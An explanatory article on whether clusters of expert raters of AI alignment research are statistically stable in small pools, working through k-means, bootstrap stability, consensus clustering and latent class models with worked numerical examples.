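# Statistical stability of latent rater clusters in small expert pools

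## Grouping expert raters by their ratings

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Here the objects are experts who judge alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Each expert scores some proposals, papers or experiment reports. An analyst then groups the experts by their scores alone, ignoring employer, training and professed school of thought. The resulting groups are called latent clusters. It is hard to determine statistically whether these clusters are reliable, because the field has few qualified raters and each can judge only a limited number of items.

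The usual alternative to grouping raters is to average their scores. This works well when raters share a standard and differ by accident, since accidental differences tend to cancel, but badly when raters belong to rival schools of thought. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate the importance of research topics in AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. Seven of them rated "feature and circuit analysis", which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Their ratings had a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven ratings fit those figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Neither set contains a 3, so none of the seven chose "neutral", the rating closest to the mean.

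Disagreement among experts on one topic is weak evidence that they belong to different schools of thought. Stronger evidence would require the same experts to disagree with each other on many items, and clustering is one way to look for that pattern.

Research on text annotation gives some reason for caution about grouping experts by declared affiliation instead of by their ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement among people who label text for language software. It found that majority labels can hide minority views and that group identity predicts individual labels unevenly. For instance, political attitudes are associated with judgements of toxic language, but demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on plainer tasks such as judging word similarity. These findings apply to alignment experts only by analogy.

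For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up version of current language models, and four expected something quite different, though all 17 would be called AI safety experts. McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, which may exaggerate the split. Several interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential safety organisation, but nobody from it was available to interview. If its members hold a distinct set of views, no clustering method could find that group without ratings from them.

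### Why the pools are small

Expert raters are scarce even before they are grouped. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, describes its research community as "relatively small and fluid", whereas large publishers in established fields have thousands of potential reviewers. *An Alignment Journal*, the post in which managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the journal, treats reviewer attention as the scarce resource. In October 2026 the journal listed four papers under review, each needing two or three reviewers. None had enough reviewers, and two had none.

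Careful ratings also take time. The Alignment Journal wants reviewers to check proofs and conceptual arguments, and it plans to set a nominal deadline of four weeks and pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Fees of that size suggest that each review takes hours. In an earlier trial, for the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers budgeted for about 2.5 reviews per paper.

O'Brien and colleagues ran into the same limit with a much lighter task. They invited 515 researchers to rate whichever of 105 topics they felt competent to judge. Only 53 responded, giving 546 ratings, about a tenth of the number there would be if every respondent had rated every topic. The most-rated topic had 16 raters, and 29 topics were excluded from the analysis because they had fewer than three ratings. The published counts imply that two respondents picked at random had rated an average of about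 1.3 topics in common.

### From ratings to clusters

The raw material is a rating table, with one row per rater and one column per item. When each rater judges only some items, most cells are empty. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, and looks for a partition, meaning one complete assignment of raters to clusters. The most familiar method is k-means. Suppose that four raters score two proposals from 1 to 5:

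| Rater | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 5 |

With K = 2, k-means runs as follows.

1. Pick K starting centres. Take the rows of A and B, which is a poor choice.
2. Assign each rater to the nearest centre. C and D are both nearer to B than to A, so the clusters are A alone and B, C, D together.
3. Move each centre to the average of its raters, then repeat from step 2 until nobody changes cluster. The average of B, C and D is (2.33, 3.67). B now lies nearer to A's centre (1.4 away) than to its own (2.4 away) and changes sides. After one more round nobody moves, and the result is A with B and C with D.

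The poor start did no harm here. In larger tables, different starts can lead to different partitions, so analysts usually try many and keep the one whose raters lie closest to their centres. Empty cells are a bigger problem because k-means needs a number in every cell. The analyst has to fill the gaps with estimates or measure distance only over the items that both raters judged. K-means also returns K clusters from any table, even one filled with random ratings.

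The silhouette measures how well each rater fits their cluster. If *a* is a rater's average distance to the others in the same cluster and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. Rater A is 1.41 from B and on average 4.95 from C and D, which gives (4.95 − 1.41) / 4.95 = 0.71. B is closer to the border between the clusters and scores 0.60. The average over all four raters is 0.66, and a common rule of thumb counts anything above 0.5 as reasonable. This threshold is lenient for k-means, which chooses the partition to keep raters near their cluster centres, so even pure noise will usually score above zero.

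A different tool, the adjusted Rand index, measures how far two partitions of the same people agree. It works on pairs of raters, so the names of the clusters do not matter:

adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

"Observed" is the number of pairs of raters that both partitions place in the same cluster. "Expected" is the number that chance would give for clusters of those sizes, and "maximum" is the average of the two partitions' counts of same-cluster pairs. For example, one analysis might split six raters into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 are together in the first analysis, 7 in the second, and 4 in both. The expected number is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the maximum is (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5. Moving rater C to the other cluster therefore lowers the index from 1, its value for identical partitions, to (4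 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

### The example pool

Nobody knows the true clusters among real raters, so nobody can check whether a method has found them. This example therefore uses an invented pool of 24 raters, in two known clusters of 12, and 60 items. Each rater approves or rejects 15 items drawn at random, so each item gets six ratings on average. The ratings fill 360 of the 1,440 cells in the table of raters and items. At the Alignment Journal's planned fees, those 360 ratings would cost between $180,000 and $720,000.

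Each cluster has its own verdict on every item. The two verdicts coincide on 30 items and differ on the other 30, the contested ones. A rater follows the cluster's verdict with probability 0.8 in the version with strong schools and 0.65 in the version with weak schools. Two members of a strong school agree when both follow the verdict (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. The other rates follow in the same way:

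| How often two raters agree | Strong schools | Weak schools |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 68% | 54.5% |
| Different clusters, contested items | 32% | 45.5% |
| Different clusters, all items | 50% | 50% |

Two raters have 3.75 items in common on average. If the schools are strong, two members of the same school would agree on about 2.6 of those items, and members of opposite schools on about 1.9. If the schools are weak, the figures are 2.0 and 1.9, a difference too small to detect in a single pair. Any clustering method therefore has to pool many such comparisons.

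Averaged over all 24 raters, the expected approval rate on a contested item is 50%, but in the strong version one school approves at 80% and the other at 20%. If a journal sends a contested paper to two raters picked at random from this pool, there is a 48% chance that both come from the same school, and the outcome then depends heavily on which school it is. An editor who knew the clusters could instead pick one reviewer from each.

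The probabilities 0.8 and 0.65 are assumptions, but they can be compared with evidence on rater consistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If slips on an approve-or-reject question are independent, that rate implies that a verdict matches the rater's own settled view about 85% of the time. A member of a strong school would then hold the school's view on about 92% of items, and a member of a weak school on about 71%. Alignment experts may be more consistent than text annotators, or less consistent because their task is much harder.

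The adjusted Rand index is easier to interpret in this pool of 24 raters than in a pool of six. Assigning one rater to the wrong cluster gives a score of 0.83 against the true partition. Assigning three raters from each cluster to the wrong one lowers the score to 0.22, even though the other 18 are assigned correctly.

### A published claim of two viewpoints

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to explain why experts differ so widely on the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they informally call P(doom). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field concluded that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints". Experts with the first viewpoint see AI as a controllable tool. They think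 that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always turn them off. Experts with the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation, and they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The main evidence is a network diagram whose nodes are five of the statements and the respondent's preferred timeline for building highly capable AI. Field connected two nodes if their answers had a correlation (r) of at least 0.25 and a p-value below 0.05. At r = 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other.

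This kind of network groups statements, and grouping people takes a further step. If five respondents answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to "catastrophic risks are overstated" and each gave the same answer to "we can always turn AIs off", the two statements would correlate perfectly. Yet the respondents would be evenly spread, with no gap dividing them into two camps. Field's correlations are equally compatible with two camps and with a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to alarmed. Field also chose the statements in the diagram for their strong correlations, which makes the two groups of statements look neater than they would if all nine were included.

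To support a claim about people, Field would have to assign each respondent to a group and compare a two-group solution with one-group and three-group solutions. It would also have to check that the assignments hold when the sample changes, for example with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Field reports no grouping of respondents and no stability test.

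The sample also includes few alignment experts, with safety researchers making up only 9.3% of it. The career percentages fit a base of 86 answers, so there were probably about eight safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their mean agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Declared affiliation therefore separates raters fairly well on this question, and latent clusters would have to do better to be worth the extra effort.

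*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey, in which Bao and colleagues applied latent profile analysis, a kind of mixture model, to the answers of 2,352 AI scientists. They found five profiles of how people see AI's risks and benefits: 40.9% ambivalent, 28.8% ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. Bao and colleagues asked different questions from Field's, so their five profiles don't refute Field's two groups. A pool of 24 with the same proportions would have about ten ambivalent raters, seven ambiguous, five positive, two sceptical and none indifferent, and two people are very little evidence for a cluster.

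None of these studies had alignment researchers judge the same pieces of research, and we found no published dataset in which many of them do. The closest is the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but it covers topics rather than individual works and reports only means, counts and variances per topic, so readers can't tell which respondents agreed with each other. For now, any argument for or against latent schools among alignment reviewers has to rely on invented pools and evidence from other fields.

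### Five views on small pools

Some analysts trust clusters that keep reappearing when they repeat the fit on resampled data. Others prefer to report each rater's probability of belonging to each cluster instead of a single partition. A third view is that a few well-chosen people are enough to show that a viewpoint exists, but not how common it is. People who care mainly about prediction judge clusters only by whether they improve predictions of future ratings. Sceptics would leave a small pool undivided because they think analysts are more likely to find spurious clusters in it than real ones.

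## The view that clusters surviving resampling can be trusted

Even without knowing the true clusters, an analyst can check whether a partition reappears when the pool changes a little. Supporters of resampling treat this as the basic test of a cluster. Suppose a journal sends every contested paper to one reviewer from each of two clusters. If the clusters would have been quite different with three other researchers in the pool, the policy only balances differences that depend on who happened to accept the journal's invitation.

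The resampling test makes few assumptions. As von Luxburg explained in *Clustering stability* (2010), it needs no definition of a good cluster and works with any clustering algorithm. It assumes only that a method should give similar results on similar samples. Garge, Page and colleagues (2005) noted in *Reproducible Clusters from Microarray Research* that a classification must be replicable to be useful, though replicability doesn't guarantee usefulness. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a cluster, and the dispute is mostly over how strongly passing supports one.

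### Resampling the raters

Ideally, the analyst would recruit a second pool of experts and cluster them separately. A field with a few dozen qualified raters has no second pool, so the bootstrap imitates one by drawing from the first. For the example pool the steps are:

1. Cluster all 24 raters to get the original partition.
2. Draw 24 raters with replacement, so that some enter the resample twice or more and others not at all.
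3. Cluster the resample with the same method and the same K.
4. Compare the new clusters with the original ones, counting only raters who are in the resample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 100 times, and average the scores.

Step 4 could use the adjusted Rand index, but a single score for the whole partition can hide a bad cluster behind a good one. The statistician Christian Hennig pointed out that the same clustering can contain some very stable clusters and some extremely unstable ones. His method, published in 2007, scores each cluster separately with the Jaccard index:

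Jaccard index = (members that both clusters share) / (members that appear in either)

Because cluster names are arbitrary, Hennig compares each original cluster with the new cluster that overlaps it most. Suppose a resample contains eight of an original cluster's 12 members, and the closest new cluster holds seven of those eight and one outsider. The two clusters share seven of their nine raters, for a score of 0.78.

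*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R documentation for Hennig's software, gives rules of thumb for a cluster's average score over many bootstrap resamples. A valid, stable cluster should score at least 0.75, and a "highly stable" one at least 0.85. Between 0.6 and 0.75, a cluster may reflect some pattern, but its exact membership is highly doubtful. A cluster scoring below 0.6 should not be trusted. In any single resample, a score of 0.5 or less means the cluster has dissolved.

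These thresholds are easier to judge next to the adjusted Rand index. The table shows how both scores change if a new fit of all 24 raters swaps equal numbers of raters between the two clusters of 12.

| Raters swapped from each cluster | Jaccard index | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Two unrelated partitions into halves would average 0 on the adjusted Rand index but 0.41 on the Jaccard index, because each cluster is scored against its best match. A Jaccard score of 0.6 is therefore only 0.19 above chance.

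Resampling also gives a co-membership matrix, which records how often each pair of raters falls in the same cluster, as a share of the resamples that contain both. In the example pool, about 40% of resamples contain both members of a given pair, so 100 resamples give about 40 comparisons per pair. A pair that shares a cluster in 38 of those 40 has an entry of 0.95. An entry of 0.5 means the pair was split as often as it was grouped, so the resamples don't show whether the two raters belong together. An analyst can then cluster the raters again using the matrix as the similarity measure, a method called consensus clustering.

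### Small groups drop out of the resamples

Each draw misses a given rater with probability 23/24. A resample makes 24 independent draws, so it leaves that rater out with probability (23/24)²⁴ = 0.36. The average resample of the example pool contains 15.4 different raters, and repeats fill the other 8.6 places. As the sample size grows, the chance of missing a given rater approaches 1/e, or about 37%. Haslbeck and Wulff (2016) used this limit in *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* to calculate that two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original objects.

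A school of 12 raters survives resampling well because about eight of its members appear in each resample, but a small school does not. Suppose three of the 24 raters, A, B and C, form a school.

- A resample misses all three with probability (21/24)²⁴ = 0.041.
- It misses both B and C with probability (22/24)²⁴ = 0.124. This includes the cases where it misses A as well, so the chance that A turns up alone is 0.124 − 0.041 = 0.083.
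- B or C could equally be the only one left, so the chance of exactly one member is 3 × 0.083 = 0.25.

In 29% of resamples (0.25 + 0.041), the school therefore has one distinct member or none, and no method could find it there.

This limits the school's stability score. Suppose the clustering method recovers the school perfectly whenever a resample includes at least two members, and puts a lone member in a cluster of eight, for a Jaccard score of 1/8. If a resample with no members counts as zero, the school averages 0.71 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.74. That is just below the threshold for a stable cluster, even though the school is real and the method makes no avoidable mistakes. On the same assumptions, a school of two could score at most 0.46 and a school of four at most 0.89.

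Scores for small groups also change in large steps. If a three-member cluster reappears with one outsider added, its score falls from 1 to 0.75. Hennig's software counts a cluster as recovered only if its score is above 0.75, so this one would not count.

### Duplicated raters

The 8.6 repeats create a different problem. A rater who enters a resample twice becomes two identical rows at distance zero, which looks like perfect agreement between two people. In the k-means example with four raters, a resample containing A, A, C and D puts both copies of A in one cluster, with a silhouette of 1. A's silhouette was 0.71 in the original data, and it rose without any change in the ratings.

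The effect is large where the real signal is weak. Two different members of a weak school agree on 54.5% of the items that both have judged, while a rater always agrees with their own copy. In a resample of the example pool, an average of one in 12 same-school pairs consists of a rater and a copy. These pairs raise average agreement within the school from 54.5% to 58.3%, while agreement between schools stays at 50%, so the apparent gap almost doubles. Methods that estimate how widely each cluster spreads can make larger errors, because two identical rows allow them to fit a cluster of zero width. One such program has problems with repeated points, according to the R manual.

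Keeping only one copy of each rater, the obvious remedy and the default in Hennig's software, can make the wrong numbers of clusters look too stable. In *Validation of K-means Clustering*, Mucha and Bartel (2017) drew 250 bootstrap samples from each dataset and ran k-means on each sample with and without the repeats. On data without any groups (300 points scattered around a single centre), dropping the repeats gave clearly higher stability for almost every number of clusters from 2 to 11. On data with three real groups, both versions correctly favoured three clusters, but the version without repeats again overstated the stability of the wrong numbers. Mucha and Bartel conjectured that repeats help because they come mainly from dense regions and give those regions more weight.

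Duplicates make a cluster look tighter than it is within a resample, and removing them can exaggerate how often clusters recur across resamples. An analyst can avoid the first problem by not computing silhouettes on resamples that contain duplicates. The second problem matters more for the view that surviving clusters can be trusted, because Hennig's thresholds are usually applied to scores from the default setting, which removes duplicates.

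### Subsampling and added noise

Subsampling avoids copies by drawing a smaller number of raters without replacement, but the analyst has to choose how many. Von Luxburg points out that too large a change to the data can destroy the structure, while too small a change makes every partition look stable. A pool of 24 leaves little room between the two. Half of all subsamples of 12 include at most one member of a school of three. Leaving out only two raters reduces that school to a single member in just 1% of subsamples, but it hardly tests stability. Mucha and Bartel report that k-means validation with 90% subsamples did very badly at finding the true number of clusters.

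Another option is to keep all 24 raters, so that no school can vanish from the sample, and disturb their ratings. On approve-or-reject ratings, this means flipping some verdicts at random, and again the analyst has to decide how many. Flipping 25%, the rate at which text annotators contradicted themselves in the finding that Xu and Jurgens cite, would count the raters' slips twice, because the original ratings already contain them. It would also lower a strong school's probability of following its verdict from 0.8 to 0.65 (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), the same probability as in the weak version of the pool.

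Researchers disagree about how well noise works. According to the R manual, adding noise to every point did not perform well in Hennig's 2007 study. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, found noise better than resampling. They raised the noise gradually until no clusters remained, rather than using a single level, and also checked for stable subgroups inside each cluster. With k-means on 73 artificial datasets, one version of their method found the right number of clusters in 50, compared with 45 and 20 for two older resampling methods. The choice of resampling method therefore mattered more in this test than the choice between noise and the better resampling method.

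### When a wrong partition is stable

The strongest objection to this view came from theorists. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, asked what stability measures when samples are very large. They defined instability as the expected distance between the partitions that a method produces from two independent samples of the same size:

instability(K, n) = E[distance(partition of sample 1, partition of sample 2)]

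Here *n* is the number of raters in each sample. An ideal version of k-means would always find the partition with the smallest total squared distance between raters and their cluster centres. Its instability would go to zero as *n* grows if exactly one partition of the underlying population achieves that minimum, but would stay above zero if several partitions tie.

As samples grow, the total that k-means minimises gets closer to its value in the whole population. If the population has one best solution, two large samples will therefore give nearly the same centres and nearly the same partition. When several solutions are equally good, small differences between the samples determine which one k-means finds. For example, if three schools of raters sit at equal distances from each other and the analyst asks for two clusters, k-means has to merge two of the schools, and all three possible pairs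 are equally good. Two samples then agree on the pair only a third of the time.

This result does not require K to be correct. If two of three schools lie close together, k-means with K = 2 merges them every time and looks perfectly stable. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters by aggregation of calibrated clustering validity* (Akhanli and Hennig, 2020) describes a similar case, in which four distinct clusters form two well-separated pairs and the two-cluster solution may be more stable than the four-cluster one. Exact ties require symmetry, which real populations rarely have, so in large samples the ideal version of k-means would be stable for almost any K.

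Clusters can also survive resampling when the population has no groups. Suppose that opinion on AI risk is spread evenly from 1 (relaxed) to 5 (alarmed), and that a survey measures each person's position exactly. K-means with K = 2 has a single best solution, which cuts the range at 3 and puts the centres at 2 and 4. With a pool of 24, a large-sample approximation suggests that the cut moves by about 5% of the range between resamples, enough for about one rater to change sides. If a resample contains eight raters from one half and seven from the other, and one of the eight changes sides, both clusters score 7/8, or 0.88, which is "highly stable" on Hennig's scale. Surviving resampling would therefore not have shown that Field's respondents form two camps.

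Lopsided clusters can look stable simply because of their sizes. Haslbeck and Wulff showed that instability depends on cluster sizes even when assignments are random. Two random partitions of 24 raters disagree on about 50% of pairs if each splits the raters 12 and 12, but on only about 27% if each splits them 22 and 2, because most pairs fall in the large cluster both times. A method that splits off two eccentric raters therefore has an advantage on any stability score that, unlike the adjusted Rand index, does not correct for chance.

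Resampling also leaves each rater's own ratings unchanged, so it repeats some mistakes. A rater in the example pool judges about 7.5 contested items. In the weak version, about 20% of raters will by chance side with the other school on most of these items, or tie and be assigned to it at random. That is about five of the 24 raters, compared with one in the strong version. Even an analyst who knew both schools' verdicts would put those five raters in the wrong cluster in every resample that contained them. The partition could look stable while its adjusted Rand index against the true grouping was only about 0.3. Detecting this error requires new ratings or a separate test that resamples the items.

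### Four clusters preferred to two

Mourer and colleagues produced a simple failure on a computer. They generated points from two correlated Gaussians, which form two elongated clouds. K-means with K = 2 separated the clouds almost perfectly. Every other K cut through the clouds, and K = 4 cut each one through its dense middle. Two was therefore the only sensible answer, and they tried four ways of finding it:

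| Method | First choice of K | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Compare overlapping subsamples | 6 | 4 |
| Split the data in half and carry labels across | 4 | 6 |
| Their own index, with the bootstrap | 1 | 4 |
| Their own index, with added noise | 2 | |

All three resampling methods rated four clusters as more stable than two. Trying different starting centres for k-means did not help. The theory explains this result, because the data had no symmetry, so each K had one best solution and resampling barely moved the boundaries. Noise pushed points across the boundaries in the dense regions, which showed that the four-cluster solution was arbitrary.

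Von Luxburg offers a partial defence. The theorem assumes a version of k-means that always finds the best solution, but the real algorithm is sensitive to its starting centres, and this sensitivity helps reveal excess clusters. If the data contain two well-separated groups and K = 3, a third centre has to land in one of them. Under suitable starting rules, k-means splits one group about half the time and the other group the rest of the time, so the result is unstable, whereas with K = 2 it is stable. The proof covers only a simple one-dimensional case with two groups, but von Luxburg expects that, more generally, too many clusters tend to be unstable, the right number tends to be stable, and too few can be either.

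Mourer and colleagues answer that the usual practice of keeping the best result from many starts removes most of this instability. Only small movement at the cluster boundaries remains, and resampling a large dataset produces little of it.

This criticism applies less to small pools, since drawing 24 raters with replacement changes the data a great deal. Four clusters of six raters would rarely survive resampling as easily as four clusters in a dataset of thousands of points. But Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, without strong assumptions about the population, nobody can bound the gap between the stability of a finite sample and the "true" stability. A good stability score from 24 raters could therefore come from a population in which the clusters are much less stable.

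### Consensus clustering without any groups

Biologists, who have the most experience with these methods, use consensus clustering to sort patients into disease subtypes by gene activity. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) ran a popular version on simulated data with a single group. They measured stability by the proportion of ambiguous pairs, those whose co-membership is close to neither 0 nor 1. This proportion fell steadily as they raised K from 2 to 10, so the method recommended ten clusters instead of one.

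Part of the reason is that two raters rarely share a small cluster by chance. If 24 raters are divided at random into eight clusters of three, any two share a cluster only 9% of the time. Over many repetitions, most entries in the co-membership matrix will be near 0.09. A score that treats every entry below 0.1 as clear-cut would count most pairs as settled, even though the assignments are random.

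John and colleagues also reanalysed seven published datasets in which researchers had reported subtypes. They found no significant evidence of any groups in two of them, a lupus study and a breast cancer study that had each reported seven subtypes. The lowest p-values for any number of clusters were 0.15 and 0.27. Data without groups could therefore plausibly have produced equally stable results, although the subtypes may still be real, since a test can miss real groups. The lupus researchers had not used consensus clustering, so the finding does not reflect on that method alone.

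### Comparison with structureless data

Defenders of resampling accept these failures but argue that a raw stability score, such as 0.8, means little until the analyst compares it with what the same procedure gives on similar data with no groups. John and colleagues designed their method, M3C, to make that comparison. It simulates many datasets that have a single group but keep the correlations between genes in the real data. It then runs the same consensus clustering on each and calculates how often the simulated data look at least as stable as the real data. When they tested M3C on simulated data with one group, it correctly gave no significant result for any K.

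The simplest reference for a rating table is a set of copies in which each item's verdicts are shuffled among the raters who judged it. Each item keeps its approval rate, and the empty cells stay where they are, but any tendency of particular raters to agree disappears. The analyst clusters and resamples a few hundred shuffled tables and sees where the real table's score falls among theirs. This comparison accounts for the high chance level of the Jaccard index, the tendency of lopsided clusters to score higher and the effects of a small pool, because all three also affect the shuffled tables.

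Comparing the real table with shuffled ones does not distinguish separate groups from a smooth range of opinion. Raters who sit close together on a range from relaxed to alarmed also agree more than chance, and shuffling removes that agreement too. The real table would then look more clustered than the shuffled ones even if it contained no separate groups. An M3C-style reference would keep the smooth range by preserving the correlations between items, but small pools have too little data to estimate those correlations. In the example pool, an average of only 1.4 raters have judged both items in any given pair. The analyst would have to assume a model of the smooth range and simulate from that, and the result would depend on the assumption.

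Von Luxburg is also less confident than John and colleagues about how much such corrections help. In von Luxburg's experience, which was not a systematic study, adjusting stability scores against a reference often made no difference. Mourer and colleagues later ran a large comparison of stability methods, but none of the studies reviewed here tested these corrections on sparse tables with a few dozen raters.

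### Instability as a warning

A more modest defence uses resampling only to reject clusters. Von Luxburg considers it clear that nobody should accept a completely unstable solution. *Omada* describes a tool for grouping patients by gene activity. On simulated data in which all patients belonged to one class, the tool's stability scores averaged 45% and never exceeded 55%. Its developers recommend against clustering when scores are this low and suggest a minimum score of 60%.

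Resampling helps an editor with 24 reviewers avoid building a policy on unstable clusters. If the two clusters disappear in most resamples, the editor has no better reason to assign one reviewer from each than to assign two at random, and can drop the idea.

The warning is least reliable for minority schools. A real school of three can score at most about 0.74 in a pool of 24, and a real school of two would look dissolved even with perfect ratings. Before rejecting a small cluster, an analyst should calculate the highest score a group of its size could reach. If the cluster scores close to that maximum, the low score reflects the size of the pool, and only more raters from the same school could show whether the cluster is real.

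## The view that cluster membership should be modelled as uncertain

A partition assigns every rater to exactly one cluster, however little evidence there is. Suppose two raters in the weak version of the example pool have each judged seven contested items. One agreed with the first school's verdict on all seven, the other on four. A partition would put both in the first school. An analyst who knew the two schools' verdicts would calculate that the first rater belongs there with probability 0.987 and the second with probability 0.65. Supporters of model-based clustering want to report these probabilities instead of a partition. An editor looking for one reviewer from each school could then choose the first rater with some confidence and pass over the second.

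### The latent class model

The usual tool is the latent class model, which treats the rating table as a mixture of a few kinds of rater. For approve-or-reject ratings it has two sets of unknowns:

- πₖ is the share of raters who belong to cluster k.
- pₖⱼ is the probability that a member of cluster k approves item j.

The model assumes that ratings are independent within a cluster, as Linzer and Lewis explain in *poLCA*, a description of software that fits it. Once the analyst knows a rater's cluster, the verdict on one item gives no further clue to the verdict on the next. The probability of all the ratings from rater i is therefore

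P(ratings of rater i) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(xᵢⱼ | k)

Here xᵢⱼ is the rater's verdict on item j, and P(xᵢⱼ | k) equals pₖⱼ for an approval and 1 − pₖⱼ for a rejection. The product runs only over the items that this rater judged, so empty cells need no estimates. Multiplying these probabilities over all raters gives the likelihood of the table.

Leaving out the empty cells is safe if the gaps have nothing to do with the clusters, as in the example pool. But O'Brien and colleagues let respondents choose their topics. If one school avoids certain topics, the gaps are evidence of membership that this model does not use. Software can also discard usable data. According to R Documentation's *poLCA*, the program by default removes every case with a missing value. That would delete all 24 raters in the example pool, because each has 45 empty cells.

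Bayes' rule turns the model into membership probabilities:

P(rater i is in cluster k) = πₖ × Πⱼ P(xᵢⱼ | k) / (the same expression summed over all clusters)

In the example pool the uncontested items cancel out. Each contested item multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the schools are strong and by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 if they are weak. For a rater with seven contested items, the probability of belonging to the first school is:

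| Items on which the rater followed the first school | Strong schools | Weak schools |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9999 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

These probabilities would flag many of the weak-school raters who side with the wrong school by chance, an error that resampling the raters cannot detect. Of the misplaced raters with seven contested items, 72% split four to three, so the model would give them a probability of only 0.65. But this assumes the schools' verdicts are known, and an analyst would have to estimate them from the same ratings.

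### Fitting the model

Expectation-maximisation (EM) searches for the values of πₖ and pₖⱼ that make the observed table most likely.

1. Give each rater random membership probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Set each πₖ to the average membership probability for cluster k. Set each pₖⱼ to the share of approvals among the raters of item j, weighting each rater by their probability of belonging to cluster k.
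3. Recalculate every rater's membership probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the search may stop at a local peak, so EM needs many starts, as k-means does.

EM returns one best set of values, whereas Bayesian sampling returns thousands of plausible sets. The analyst first chooses a prior, which sets how plausible each value is before any ratings are considered. Gibbs sampling, a common method, then works as follows.

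1. Assign each rater to a random cluster.
2. Draw the cluster shares at random from the range that the prior and the current cluster sizes make plausible.
3. Draw each pₖⱼ in the same way, using the prior and the current members' verdicts on item j.
4. Draw a new cluster for each rater, using the membership probabilities that these values imply.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and discard the early draws.

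A rater's membership probability for a cluster is the share of the remaining draws that place the rater there. This probability reflects uncertainty about the schools' verdicts, because the estimated verdicts vary from draw to draw. EM, by contrast, computes its probabilities as if the estimated verdicts were exactly right. In these versions of both methods, the analyst fixes the number of clusters, K, beforehand, though some analysts choose it with a criterion such as BIC or put a prior on it.

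### Label switching

The model sums over the clusters, so their order does not affect the likelihood. If clusters 1 and 2 swap their shares and all their approval probabilities, every rater's ratings have the same probability as before. K clusters can be labelled in K! ways (120 for five clusters), all with equal likelihood. If the prior is also symmetric across clusters, the labellings remain equally probable however much data is collected.

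This causes little trouble for EM, which stops at one naming. A Bayesian sampler can move between namings during a run, so that "cluster 1" means one school in some draws and the other school in the rest. Suppose that a run has 1,000 draws and the names swap halfway through:

| | Draws 1–500 | Draws 501–1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of a contested item in cluster 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
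| Approval rate of the same item in cluster 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rater A's probability of being in cluster 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Rater B's probability of being in cluster 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the averages, the two clusters are identical and both raters could belong to either one, although every draw separated them clearly. Stephens (2000) warned in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* that such averaging "often leads to nonsensical answers".

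Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, demonstrated the effect on measurements of 1,000 crabs, which may come from two subspecies. When the cluster names were mixed, the two clusters had the same average and every crab's membership probability was close to one half. The same mixing happened by accident in a genetics paper, *Profile-likelihood Bayesian model averaging for two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization*, where two effects averaged 0.13 and 0.18 over about 400,000 draws. After the researchers sorted the draws into two groups, the averages were 0.90 and −0.59.

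A run in which the cluster names never switch is easier to read but may be less trustworthy. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 points from four well-separated clusters and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 steps. It found all four averages but visited only one of the 24 equivalent ways to name the clusters. A sampler that misses equally good solutions could also miss a different grouping of the raters.

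### Restoring consistent names

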